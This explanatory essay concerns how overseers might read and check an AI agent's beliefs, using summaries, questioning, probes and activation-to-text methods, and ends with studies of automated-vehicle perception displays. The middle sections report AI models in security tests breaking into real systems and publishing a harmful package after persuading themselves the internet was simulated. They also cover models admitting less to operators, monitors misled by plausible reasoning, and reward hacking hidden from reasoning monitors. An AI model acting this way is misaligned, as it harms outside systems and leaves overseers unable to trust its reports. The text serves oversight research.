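Training can reduce the damage. Lidayan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with extra rewards for good summaries. In a code-guessing game, a program computed from the history exactly which characters were still possible, and the agent received a reward when its summary matched. This agent averaged 9.0 wrong guesses per game, compared with 9.7 for an agent trained with the full history and 10.8 for one that used summaries but got no reward for their accuracy.

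Most real work has no such answer key. In a programming task where the agent had to question a simulated user before writing code, the researchers instead rewarded summaries that made the user's last reply easy to reconstruct. The agent's code passed 47.9% of the tests, compared with 45.5% without this reward and 51.9% with the full history. It used less than half as much memory as the full-history agent.

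The method adds a modest amount of computation. Each step needs two calls to the model instead of one, but the second call has less to read and often needs less reasoning. DeepSeek R1 generated 24% fewer reasoning tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per step than with the full history, while Gemini 2.5 Pro generated 48% more. By step 20, the summaries were 21% to 52% as long as the histories, depending on the model. None of the tests went beyond 20 steps, so it's unclear how well the method would work over a day of office work.

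Lidayan and colleagues also trained some agents with a penalty for long summaries. Such a penalty teaches an agent to leave out whatever the task doesn't require, which may include details an overseer would use to spot a mistake.

A developer could avoid the loss in performance by letting the agent keep its full history and also asking it for a summary. When Lidayan and colleagues tried this, agents with both generally did better than agents with the summary alone in cases where the bottleneck hurt performance significantly. But this arrangement is less useful to an overseer, because the agent can act on information in the history that isn't in the summary, or ignore the summary entirely.

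Summaries also tend to leave out doubt. According to *Belief Memory* (2026), existing memory systems for agents store conclusions drawn from noisy observations as if they were established facts. For the rota, "file saved" records only a conclusion, while "clicked Save, no confirmation seen" records the evidence and shows what is missing. A developer could ask for lines like the second in the prompt.

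It would also help to check that the summary responds to what happened. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test for agents in simulated households, in which researchers replace the feedback from a successful action in a recorded episode with "Nothing happens". The same test would work here. If the rota agent writes "file saved" whether the screen shows a confirmation or an error, its summary reflects what usually happens after a click on Save.

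### Asking the agent

An overseer can also stop the agent and ask, "Has the rota been saved?" This requires no redesign and works with any agent that can answer in words. It's best to ask a copy of the agent's session, so the question doesn't change what the original does next. Each question takes one more call to the model, which uses little compute unless the history is very long. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes some version of "ask the model what it thinks" as the most common approach in practice.

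The answer to a follow-up question may be more accurate than the belief the agent was acting on. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a question lets a model reread its whole context and combine clues it had not put together before. Asked about the rota, the agent might notice the grey message for the first time and answer "No". If that answer reached the original agent, the agent could save the file again. If it reached only the display, the overseer would see a correct belief while the agent closed the tab, still believing the file was saved.

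An agent's answer about its environment can also be less accurate than its belief. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* lists unreliable self-reporting first among the problems with measuring what a language model believes. A model might say what it expects the questioner wants to hear, or follow an instruction hidden in a web page.

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) show that an instruction can badly distort a model's answers. They gave Tulu-2-13b, a 13-billion-parameter model, short stories about two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food, and asked it about each fact. It got all six facts right for 93% of the stories. When they put the line "Always answer the opposite" before the story, the figure fell to 4%. Tulu-2-13b is old and small by current standards, and newer models may resist such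 a crude instruction better, but any method that relies on a model's answers is exposed to this kind of interference.

Developers can train models to answer such questions better. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) gave language models access to the true state of a simple text world during training, then queried the state with ordinary text prompts. This training significantly improved the models' tracking of the state. The method requires knowing the true state at each moment in the training data, which is easy for a simulated file system but hard for a busy street.

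The wording of the question probably matters too. A question like "Has the rota been saved?" encourages the agent to say yes. The overseer can instead ask for evidence they can check, with a question like "What appeared on the screen after you clicked Save?", though the answer reveals less about what the agent has concluded.

### Reading beliefs from activations

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers before producing the next word. If those numbers encode what the model takes to be true, someone with access to them could read it without relying on the model's answers.

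The usual tool for this is a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and outputs a fact. To build one for the rota agent, researchers would record activations from many sessions in which a save had clearly worked or clearly failed. They would average the activations for each outcome $i$ and subtract the overall average, which leaves a direction $u_i$. For a new activation $Z$, the probe computes

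$$\text{score}_i = u_i \cdot Z$$

and reports the outcome with the highest score, or nothing if every score is below a threshold. Running the probe takes a few multiplications, so it could run at every step. The expensive parts are collecting labelled examples for each kind of fact and getting access to the activations, which companies that sell models through an online service generally don't provide.

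In early work on simple text worlds, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that probes on two language models, BART and T5, could read the current properties of objects as a text described them changing. Editing the internal representations of those properties also predictably changed the text that the models generated.

A single probe can detect that "saved" is represented somewhere, but if the agent has several files open, the probe can't show which one the agent believes is saved. Feng and colleagues first find the items and then work out which belong together. Given "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", one probe finds the names and another finds the countries. The activation for each word contains a component that links it to its partner, so "Alice" and "Laos" resemble each other in about 50 of the 5,120 dimensions. The method matches each country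 to the name it most resembles in those dimensions and outputs statements such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos). For the rota agent, the output might be Saved(rota) or Saved(holiday list).

The table compares these probes with asking the model. The score is the number of statements in both the correct set and the reported set, divided by the number in either, so a perfect report scores 1.

| Input | Asking the model | Probes |
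|---|---|---|
| Simple English sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Simple sentences, told to answer the opposite | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Short stories, told to answer the opposite | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish, told to answer the opposite | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Stories in Spanish, model trained to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The probes' readings hardly changed when the instruction corrupted the model's answers, even though Feng and colleagues had trained the probes only on simple English sentences. For the last row, the researchers had trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish text, as an attacker might, and the probes still recovered most of the facts. In a separate test, the model tended to answer that people in stereotypically male jobs were men, even when the text stated otherwise. The probes showed a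 weaker form of the same bias, which suggests that some of the bias was already in the model's picture of the situation.

Without interference, asking the model worked as well as using the probes, or better. The probes got all six facts right for only 55% of the English stories, so a display based on them would have contained at least one error almost half the time, and an overseer would soon learn to ignore it. Feng and colleagues also used a small, fixed set of names, countries, jobs and foods. With three people instead of two, their measure no longer clearly separated the second from the third.

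Their stories also had no changes of state, whereas a save is one. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested models on texts about objects in boxes and a series of operations on them. Probes on Llama-3.1-70B did not find a consistent representation of the overall state at the end of the text. One explanation is that a model works out where an object is only when it needs the location. If so, there may be no belief about the rota to read until the agent reaches the decision that depends on it, and a probe used too early would return noise.

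A probe for beliefs also differs from an error detector. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that, compared with features of the question alone, activations improved predictions of whether a model's answer was correct by about three percentage points or less. The paper's explanation is that correctness depends on how the answer relates to the world, and the model need not represent that relation. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much activations improved on a detector that used only the model's output. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the gains were 0.029 and 0.060 for two models on multiple-choice questions, and 0.004 or less on a task where the output was already very informative.

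These results are a bigger problem for an automatic alarm that reads only the agent's activations than for a belief display. The display only has to show that the agent believes the rota is saved, because the overseer can check the spreadsheet to see whether it is.

Probes do better on questions about the model itself. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model would fail a task without an outside tool, scoring 0.89–0.96 on the same scale across six models. The model's activations contained this information even when the model didn't call the tool. So an agent's activations might contain a sign that the rota needs checking even when the agent doesn't check it.

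### Turning activations into text

Building a probe for every fact that might matter is impractical, so researchers have begun training language models to describe activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The training examples included questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words before or after a passage. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter one, which is little compute by the standards of the field.

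The oracles could recover some information that models had been trained to hide. In one test, a model gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. That is still too inaccurate for a display that overseers would rely on. Facts about the environment that the agent has no reason to hide may be easier to read.

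For the rota, the overseer could ask the oracle, "Does the agent believe the file is saved?" *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a very similar question about whether a model believes it is in an evaluation or in real use. The paper presents the two options in both orders, because an oracle may favour whichever comes last.

An oracle can give a plausible answer that has little to do with the agent's belief. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. An oracle that recovered "clicked Save" could guess that the file was saved, whatever the agent believed. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles can have blind spots for specific concepts after fine-tuning. In oracles trained by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, simple rewordings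 of a question raised or lowered scores by about ten percentage points.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a method that needs no questions, the natural language autoencoder. One model turns an activation $h$ into a short description, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The training rewards both for making the rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$ close to the original, that is, for reducing

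$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2.$$

A description that leaves out important information makes the activation harder to rebuild. After training, the rebuilt activations captured 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

One of their cases resembles the rota problem. Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum using a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before the tool replied and then relied on that answer, and a separate method for tracing influences inside the model supported this account. An agent that expected its save to succeed might ignore an error message in the same way. The descriptions helped to explain the conflict over the sum, but anyone comparing the tool's output with the model's answer in the action log would have seen it without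 them.

The descriptions were more useful for a belief that didn't appear in the text. The researchers applied the method to 16 safety and capability tests to see whether the model thought it was being tested. The descriptions indicated this belief in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the tests, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned it. The percentages are rough because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each transcript. On one test, the descriptions indicated the belief less often than the model stated it.

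The descriptions also contain many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. This is a serious weakness for a belief display, which has to get details such as "the file is saved" right, not just themes such as "the agent is thinking about saving a file".

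The method is also slow because it generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation. The researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An overseer could still use the method at a few critical moments, such as just before the agent closes the tab.

### When the readout reports what a person would believe

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a difficulty that would remain even with unlimited access and computing power. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and it carries out plans whose predicted video looks good to people. A plan too complicated for anyone to follow might let a thief take the diamond while a tampered camera still shows it in place. To predict that video correctly, the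 system must in some sense represent the tampering.

People would like to ask whether the diamond is still there. So they train a reporter, an extra part of the model that reads its internal state and answers questions. They use simple situations as training examples, because there people can be confident of the right answers. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- **The direct translator** finds out what the system represents about the diamond and puts it into words.
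- **The human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers as long as people understand what is going on. When the camera has been tampered with, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the people who label the training examples make mistakes, training will favour the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces those mistakes.

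This argument is about the worst case. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training, and they don't claim it would usually be a human simulator.

In their example the system knows more than the overseer, whereas the rota agent knows less than someone who has read the grey message. A human simulator would fail there too, by crediting the agent with knowledge it lacks. Suppose researchers label each training session by whether the file was really saved. A reporter could learn to look for the error message in the activations and conclude, as a person would, that the save had failed. The display would then read "Rota not saved" while the agent, which had the message in its input but ignored it, closed the tab. An overseer who trusted the display would expect the agent to try again and see no reason to step in.

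Feng and colleagues' results don't show which kind of reporter a probe is. When the model's answers contradicted the story, the probes reported what the story said, which any human reader would also have believed. Simple probes are at least less able than a full language model to imitate a person's reasoning. Natural language autoencoders avoid human labels in their main training stage, but their training starts from summaries in which another model, Claude Opus 4.5, guesses what a model reading the text would be thinking about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

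The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal based on pairs of situations that look identical on camera. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. For the rota, the pair would be two sessions with the same screen, one of which failed silently. The approach can only work if the agent's activations differ between the two, so it can't reveal a failure the agent hasn't noticed.

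A more direct test for the rota would use sessions in which the agent missed a visible error message. A direct translator would report "saved", while a human simulator would report "not saved". To grade the readout's answers, researchers would need separate evidence of what the agent believes, such as whether it closes the tab or tries to save again.

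## Testing whether the agent acts on the belief it states

Suppose the rota agent's display reads "Not saved" and the agent closes the tab anyway. The display is right about the rota, but an overseer would expect the agent to try saving again. A language model's statements about its situation are separate outputs from its choices of action, and training may have shaped the two differently. Someone therefore needs to check that the agent's behaviour fits its stated beliefs before relying on a display of them. A series of incidents at the AI company Anthropic in 2026 shows how easy it is to skip that check.

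### Models that called the internet a simulation

Anthropic tested its Claude models on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error that neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew about had left the connection open. Several models reached the internet and entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents on 30 July, and the company added a fourth in September.

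The most serious case for a belief display involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a harmful software package in a public repository, where 15 outside systems installed it. Early on, the model noted in its reasoning trace that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then decided that the internet it was using was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. When automated security scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

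A display reading "Environment: simulated, no internet access" would have matched both the trace and what the people running the tests believed, so they would have had no reason to question it. They needed independent evidence about the network, such as a check of whether the connection was open.

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the models' "false belief" about their surroundings. It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). On this account, the models did roughly what the exercise asked but were mistaken about where they were.

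By 31 August Anthropic was less sure. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identified motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task as faults in the models themselves. It left open how far the models had realised they were on the real internet.

In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had pursued the task recklessly. It also wrote that it should not have made such firm claims in its July account "about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed".

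### What happened when researchers edited the evidence

One of the tests behind this change of mind is simple enough to reuse. Researchers went back to two points in the Mythos 5 transcript, one where the model was still exploring what it could reach and one where it was about to commit to publishing the package. They edited the output the model had just received, or inserted new output, so that its surroundings looked more like the real internet or more like a simulation. Then they let the model continue for five turns and recorded what it wrote and did.

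At the later point, evidence of a real system raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. At the earlier point, the model acted outside the test environment in roughly 74% to 89% of runs, whichever evidence it saw. In one run, it wrote that it was looking at either the real repository or a very complete simulation and was "proceeding regardless".

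The researchers also tried a much more explicit edit, adding a line stating that the host was live on the public internet. With that line in place, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it. So the model's belief about its environment did affect its behaviour when the evidence was unambiguous.

One explanation is that the model would carry on unless it was almost certain that the target was real. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to the target being real, and $t$ the value of $p$ at which it stops. As a hypothetical example, if $t$ is 0.95, an edit that raises $p$ from 0.05 to 0.6 changes what the model says but not what it does. A careful agent would have a far lower $t$ for actions that might harm strangers. If this explanation is right, the overseer would need to know both $p$ and $t$, but a belief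 display shows at most $p$.

### How much was a false belief?

There is a reasonable case for the July diagnosis. The prompt gave the models false information, and designers deliberately make such exercises realistic, so a realistic target was not clear evidence of a real one. Many of Anthropic's training environments are also simulations, which may incline the models to assume they are in one when unsure. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* concluded that the models seemed focused on completing their assigned tests, not on independent goals.

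But Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence when shown it in isolation. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each output from the incident without the surrounding history, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs likely to come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. It called the evidence part of the simulation in 72% and did not address whether it was real in 27%. It also never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

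The model's answers to questions changed over the run as well. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to publishing the package, it said they might about 88% of the time. About 180 actions later the rate was around 15%, and it was near zero by the time the model published the package. When the model admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or did less in only 7%.

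When researchers described a question as a private note that operators would not read, the model acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise. This smaller result may be the most worrying one for anyone designing a belief display, because operators read the display and the model admitted less to them.

Soon after the July account appeared, some outside readers had objected that a reasoning trace is poor evidence of what a model believes. They asked whether anyone had tried inserting the opposite belief to see if the attack stopped. They suspected that the models adopted whichever belief let them finish the task. One reader doubted that "what did the model believe?" was a useful question.

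The two diagnoses are compatible. A model could sincerely hold a false belief because it had explained away everything that contradicted it. Attempts to read the model's internal activity didn't settle the matter either. Natural language autoencoders gave a "this is real" signal in 44 of the 234 actions in which the model referred to a simulation, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence.

Someone who is simply mistaken about their surroundings will usually stay corrected, but a model whose reasoning favours carrying on may return to the false belief. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier. An overseer who catches a false belief should probably pause the agent, or repeat the correction just before the action that depends on that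 belief.

A limit on what an agent may do shouldn't depend on what the agent believes. In August, Anthropic advised testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". An agent that finds an open connection can still obey the instruction, even though a statement that it had no access would be false.

### A procedure for checking a display

Watching an agent in ordinary use is not enough to show whether it acts on its stated beliefs. Anthropic later ran Mythos 5 through 150 simulated exercises, and it took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of them. In all of those harmful runs, the model described the systems or people it dealt with as fake in some way, so its statements fitted its behaviour very well. Yet in the edited transcripts, it kept acting at the same rate after it began to say that the target might be real, so it may sometimes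 have called things fake because it was going to carry on.

An experimenter has to change the evidence and watch both outputs. For the rota agent, the procedure might go like this:

1. **Choose a decision that depends on the belief.** Here it is whether to close the tab, which should depend on whether the rota is saved.
2. **Copy the session just before that decision and edit only the evidence.** In one version the screen reads "Saved", and in the other it reads "Not saved". A further version should make the failure impossible to miss.
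3. **Record the stated belief.** If the display relies on a question, ask it in a separate copy.
4. **Let the agent continue and record what it does.** Repeat this many times, since a language model may choose differently on each run.

Two numbers summarise the result. One is the effect of the edit on the stated belief:

$$\Delta_B = P(\text{states "saved"} \mid \text{"Saved"}) - P(\text{states "saved"} \mid \text{"Not saved"})$$

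The other is its effect on the action:

$$\Delta_A = P(\text{closes tab} \mid \text{"Saved"}) - P(\text{closes tab} \mid \text{"Not saved"})$$

If the agent states "saved" in 95% of runs with the first screen and 10% with the second, but closes the tab in 90% and 88% respectively, then $\Delta_B$ is 85 percentage points and $\Delta_A$ is 2. The display would be accurate about the rota but nearly useless for predicting whether the agent is about to lose it. The number of runs also matters, because with 100 runs per version and rates near 50%, chance alone can easily produce a difference of 10 points.

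| Stated belief | Behaviour | Likely explanation | What it implies for a belief display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | The agent noticed the evidence, and its words fit its actions | The display is a fair guide to what the agent will do |
| Changes | Stays the same | The action doesn't depend on the belief, or the agent would need to be surer before changing course | The display may be accurate, but the overseer also has to watch or block the action |
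| Stays the same | Changes | The agent responds to something that it leaves out of its statement | The display is misleading and needs another way of reading the belief, such as a probe |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The agent overlooked the evidence, discounted it, or found it too weak | The display may be showing a real misperception; repeat the test with stronger evidence |

If neither the statement nor the behaviour changes, the display may still show what the agent believes. A rota agent that overlooks "Not saved", states "saved" and closes the tab has a false belief that an overseer could catch. The version with the unmissable failure can confirm this. If the agent then states "not saved" and keeps the tab open, its statement and behaviour change together, and the ordinary error message was too easy to miss.

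Even when the written belief and the action both change, the belief may be a by-product of whatever drives the action. Researchers can check by editing the agent's writing and leaving the evidence alone. Anthropic did this with an internal research model that had broken into an outside system and then stopped after recognising a real company. In replays from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop may have been lucky. When the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, it backed off every time. It never backed off when they began with a statement that the internet was simulated, and it backed off 14% of the time after a neutral opening. The belief written in this model's reasoning could evidently control what it did next. This result differs from the one for Mythos 5, but the edits also differed, so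 the comparison doesn't establish that the two models differ.

The procedure can also show which belief the display should include. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as its fictional target. When asked directly, it said the company was real 89% of the time. It also said 75% of the time that it had permission. The table shows how often it then interacted with the company's systems after each edit.

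| Edit to the transcript | Still interacted with the real system |
|---|---|
| None | about 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | about 67% |
| A notice on the system saying that access is not permitted | about 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to the agent's decision, which depended on permission. A display for this agent should therefore show its belief about permission and preferably where that belief came from, since "Authorised: yes" looks fine but "Authorised: yes, because the name matches" would have worried almost anyone. When researchers asked Opus 4.7 who had authorised the attack and whether that covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it had no such permission.

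An edited transcript can't reproduce the original environment perfectly, and an agent restarted in the middle of a bad run may continue it partly because it has already started. Anthropic also used language models to classify most of the results. It says it trusts reasoning traces and follow-up answers more than edited transcripts because researchers have more experience interpreting them, which is a little surprising after its July mistake. But edited transcripts don't depend on the model's account of itself, and comparing two versions is less sensitive to a badly calibrated grader than relying on a single percentage.

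Running hundreds of copies of an agent in a realistic replica of its workplace is also expensive. A developer could test the few beliefs that matter most before release, and again whenever the model changes.

### When the overseer believes the agent

When an agent states a false belief, oversight can be worse than if it had stated none. Anthropic tested whether one of its automated monitors, a program built on another Claude model, would have caught the incidents. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

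The internal research model produced the opposite result. The monitor would have flagged that incident, but probably only because the model eventually noticed the harm and wrote about it in its reasoning. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged nothing, perhaps because the harm was not clear from the actions alone.

Reasoning traces are often valuable even though they can mislead. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) reports that a language model watching OpenAI's o3-mini for cheating on programming tasks could be far more effective when it read o3-mini's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. Openly planned cheating is easy to spot in the reasoning, but a false belief that sounds sincere is harder to catch, because a monitor that accepts the belief will find the rest of the plan sensible.

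Anthropic could have covered both of its cases by running two monitors, one with the agent's reasoning and one without it, and investigating if either raised an alarm. This would also cost more and probably produce more false alarms. A person could do something similar by reading the action log before reading what the agent believes. Anthropic tested only automated monitors, so it's unclear whether people would be as easily persuaded as its monitor was.

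### Why training on displayed beliefs is risky

Evidence from Google suggests that training an agent to write more accurate displays can go wrong. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking reached the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a good score without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures.

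During training, the model's use of words related to such shortcuts fell by 61%, while features of its solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. Someone who looked only at the reasoning might have concluded that the problem was going away. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training signal did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention them less.

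As a rough estimate, if the 26% increase applied to the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start would become 126 by the end, and the number of silent ones would roughly quadruple, from about 11 to about 46.

Google's run concerned reasoning about shortcuts, but the same pressure could act on a display of the agent's beliefs about its environment. Suppose reviewers mark the rota agent down whenever its display reads "Save not confirmed", because that looks careless. The agent could avoid the penalty by checking the file or by writing "Saved" without checking. Skipping the check is less work, and the reviewers may not be able to tell that the agent skipped it.

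Rewarding an agent for displaying beliefs that match the true state is safer than rewarding it for displaying beliefs that please a reader. This may work best when the agent has to act on what it writes, as Lidayan and colleagues' code-guessing agent had to. An agent that keeps its full history could learn to display accurate beliefs while basing its decisions on something else, which the edit-the-evidence test can detect.

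Developers can also apply this kind of pressure without meaning to. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on models' reasoning in a fraction of its training runs because of several misconfigurations in its training software. A display that passed the test before a round of training may therefore fail it afterwards.

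## Showing passengers what an automated vehicle detects

An automated car is one of the easier agents to build a belief display for, because it usually has a list of the objects it has detected and its passengers can also see the street through the windscreen. Passengers are unusual overseers, though, because they may be unable to intervene. In the main experiments on these displays, they could not stop the car.

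### What a missed pedestrian would look like

A designer can put the display on a dashboard tablet or on the windscreen, where each mark covers the object it refers to. The main kinds of display show a passenger different things, and a failure to detect someone would look different on each.

| Display | What it tells a passenger | How a missed pedestrian would look |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled boxes | Where the car has detected something, and what it takes it for | A person without a box |
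| Colouring by class | Which parts of the scene the car takes for people, vehicles or signs | A person in their normal colours |
| Predicted paths and intentions | Where the car expects others to go | A person with no arrow or symbol |
| Colours for uncertainty | How sure the car is about a detection or a path | No warning colour, because the car has nothing to be unsure about |
| The car's own planned path | What the car is about to do | Possibly a path that runs straight through the person |
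| Spoken descriptions | What the car has noticed, or why it is braking | Silence |

Marking detected objects on the windscreen might make it easier for passengers to notice objects the vehicle has missed. If the display tints nearly every car in the street blue, an untinted car may stand out, whereas on a separate map that car would be absent. The experiments on these displays did not test this.

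Giving different road users the same colour can also hide mistakes. Researchers at Ulm University in Germany, who have run many of the experiments, usually showed pedestrians and cyclists in the same red. If the car mistook a cyclist for a pedestrian, the display would look just as it should. The mistake would matter because cyclists move much faster.

Speech can reach passengers who are looking at their phones, but silence is as ambiguous as an empty patch of screen.

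### Colouring the street

Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021) tested displays that colour objects by class in *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*. In semantic segmentation, software assigns every pixel of an image to a class, such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian". In their first study, 32 people watched five short videos of a simulated ride, one with no display and four with colours on either a tablet or the windscreen. Participants trusted the windscreen versions more than the tablet versions and found them less mentally demanding. The simulation coloured every object perfectly, so participants had no errors to catch.

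For the second study, the researchers filmed a real ride through the centre of Ulm from the passenger seat. The 41 participants watched the video once as filmed and once with colours added by real segmentation software. The software made mistakes, and its colours flickered. The researchers left the flicker in to show that the software was uncertain.

Participants rated their own situation awareness higher with the colours (21.0, up from 16.6), but their trust hardly changed (3.31 and 3.32). Self-rated awareness can differ from what people would notice in a test, and the study didn't ask anyone to point out an error. One participant, though, wrote that the colours revealed "how bad the recognition still works", and that they had trusted the car more without the colours.

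That participant was not typical. On average, people rated the car's ability to recognise objects higher when they could see the flawed colouring than when they saw no colouring. Perhaps a bare windscreen gave them no evidence that the car had detected anything. Whatever the reason, showing people a detector's mistakes doesn't guarantee that they will think less of it.

### Beliefs against plans

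Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, came closest to comparing a car's believed state with its plan. They made three layers that they could switch on or off separately:

- **Detection** coloured the people, vehicles and signs that the software had found.
- **Prediction** put a circle above each pedestrian to show whether they were likely to cross, and drew arrows for the paths of other vehicles.
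- **Planning** drew the path that the car itself would take.

The first two layers show beliefs about the world, and the third shows an intended action. Each of 216 people watched a video of a busy street in Ulm with one of the eight possible combinations of layers. The table compares average ratings without and with each layer.

| Layer | Trust in the car (1–5) | Mental workload (1–20) | Belief that the car recognises all pedestrians (1–7) |
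|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| Prediction | No significant change | 9.9 to 12.4 | 5.7 to 4.5 |
| Planning | 3.5 to 3.1 | No significant change | No significant change |

Showing detections reduced people's wish for more information about what the car perceived, but changed little else. Showing predictions made the ride more tiring to watch and lowered people's opinion of the car. Colley and colleagues suggest that the circles may have led viewers to compare the car's guesses about each pedestrian with their own, and some of the car's guesses were wrong. If so, these viewers were doing roughly what an overseer should do. But they only gave ratings, so it is impossible to tell whether they correctly identified which guesses were wrong.

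The layers also seemed to affect each other. Adding the planned path by itself made the reasons for the car's behaviour seem less clear, but adding it alongside the detections made them seem clearer. This makes sense if people need to know what a car believes to understand its plan. For example, a path that swerves left is puzzling unless the display also shows that the car has detected a cyclist.

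Unfortunately, this result could easily be a fluke. The study analysed about 30 different ratings, and three on-off layers can produce seven separate effects on each. Even if the layers did nothing, one would expect about

$$30 \times 7 \times 0.05 \approx 10$$

significant results at the usual 5% level. The effects of predictions on workload and of the planned path on trust are strong enough (p = .001 for both) to be more believable than the effect on clarity (p = .023).

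In the group's next paper, *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023), the planned path had the opposite effect on trust. The researchers first showed 280 people a simulated ride to find the best way of drawing uncertain paths. Twelve groups saw paths with different combinations of shape, colour and transparency, and another group saw no paths. In the colour versions, each path ran from blue near the vehicle, where certainty was high, to red further ahead. The abstract says that colour conveys uncertainty best, but the results section reports no clearly best design and no significant differences in trust, felt safety or workload. The researchers chose a coloured line for their next study partly because earlier work had used one.

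In that study, 238 people watched a real ride of nearly seven minutes. Some saw the car's planned path, some saw the predicted paths of other vehicles, and others saw both or neither. Participants again gave only ratings, and trust was higher with the planned path (3.7) than without it (3.4). The abstract says that showing other vehicles' paths made people feel safer, but the results section reports no significant effect on how safe they felt.

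Showing the planned path lowered trust in 2022 and raised it in 2023, possibly because the routes or the displayed paths differed. The 2022 ride went through a crowded city centre, and the 2023 ride went through a calmer town. The researchers drew the 2022 paths by hand, while the 2023 paths came from real planning software. Whatever the reason, a designer can't count on any particular layer to raise or lower trust.

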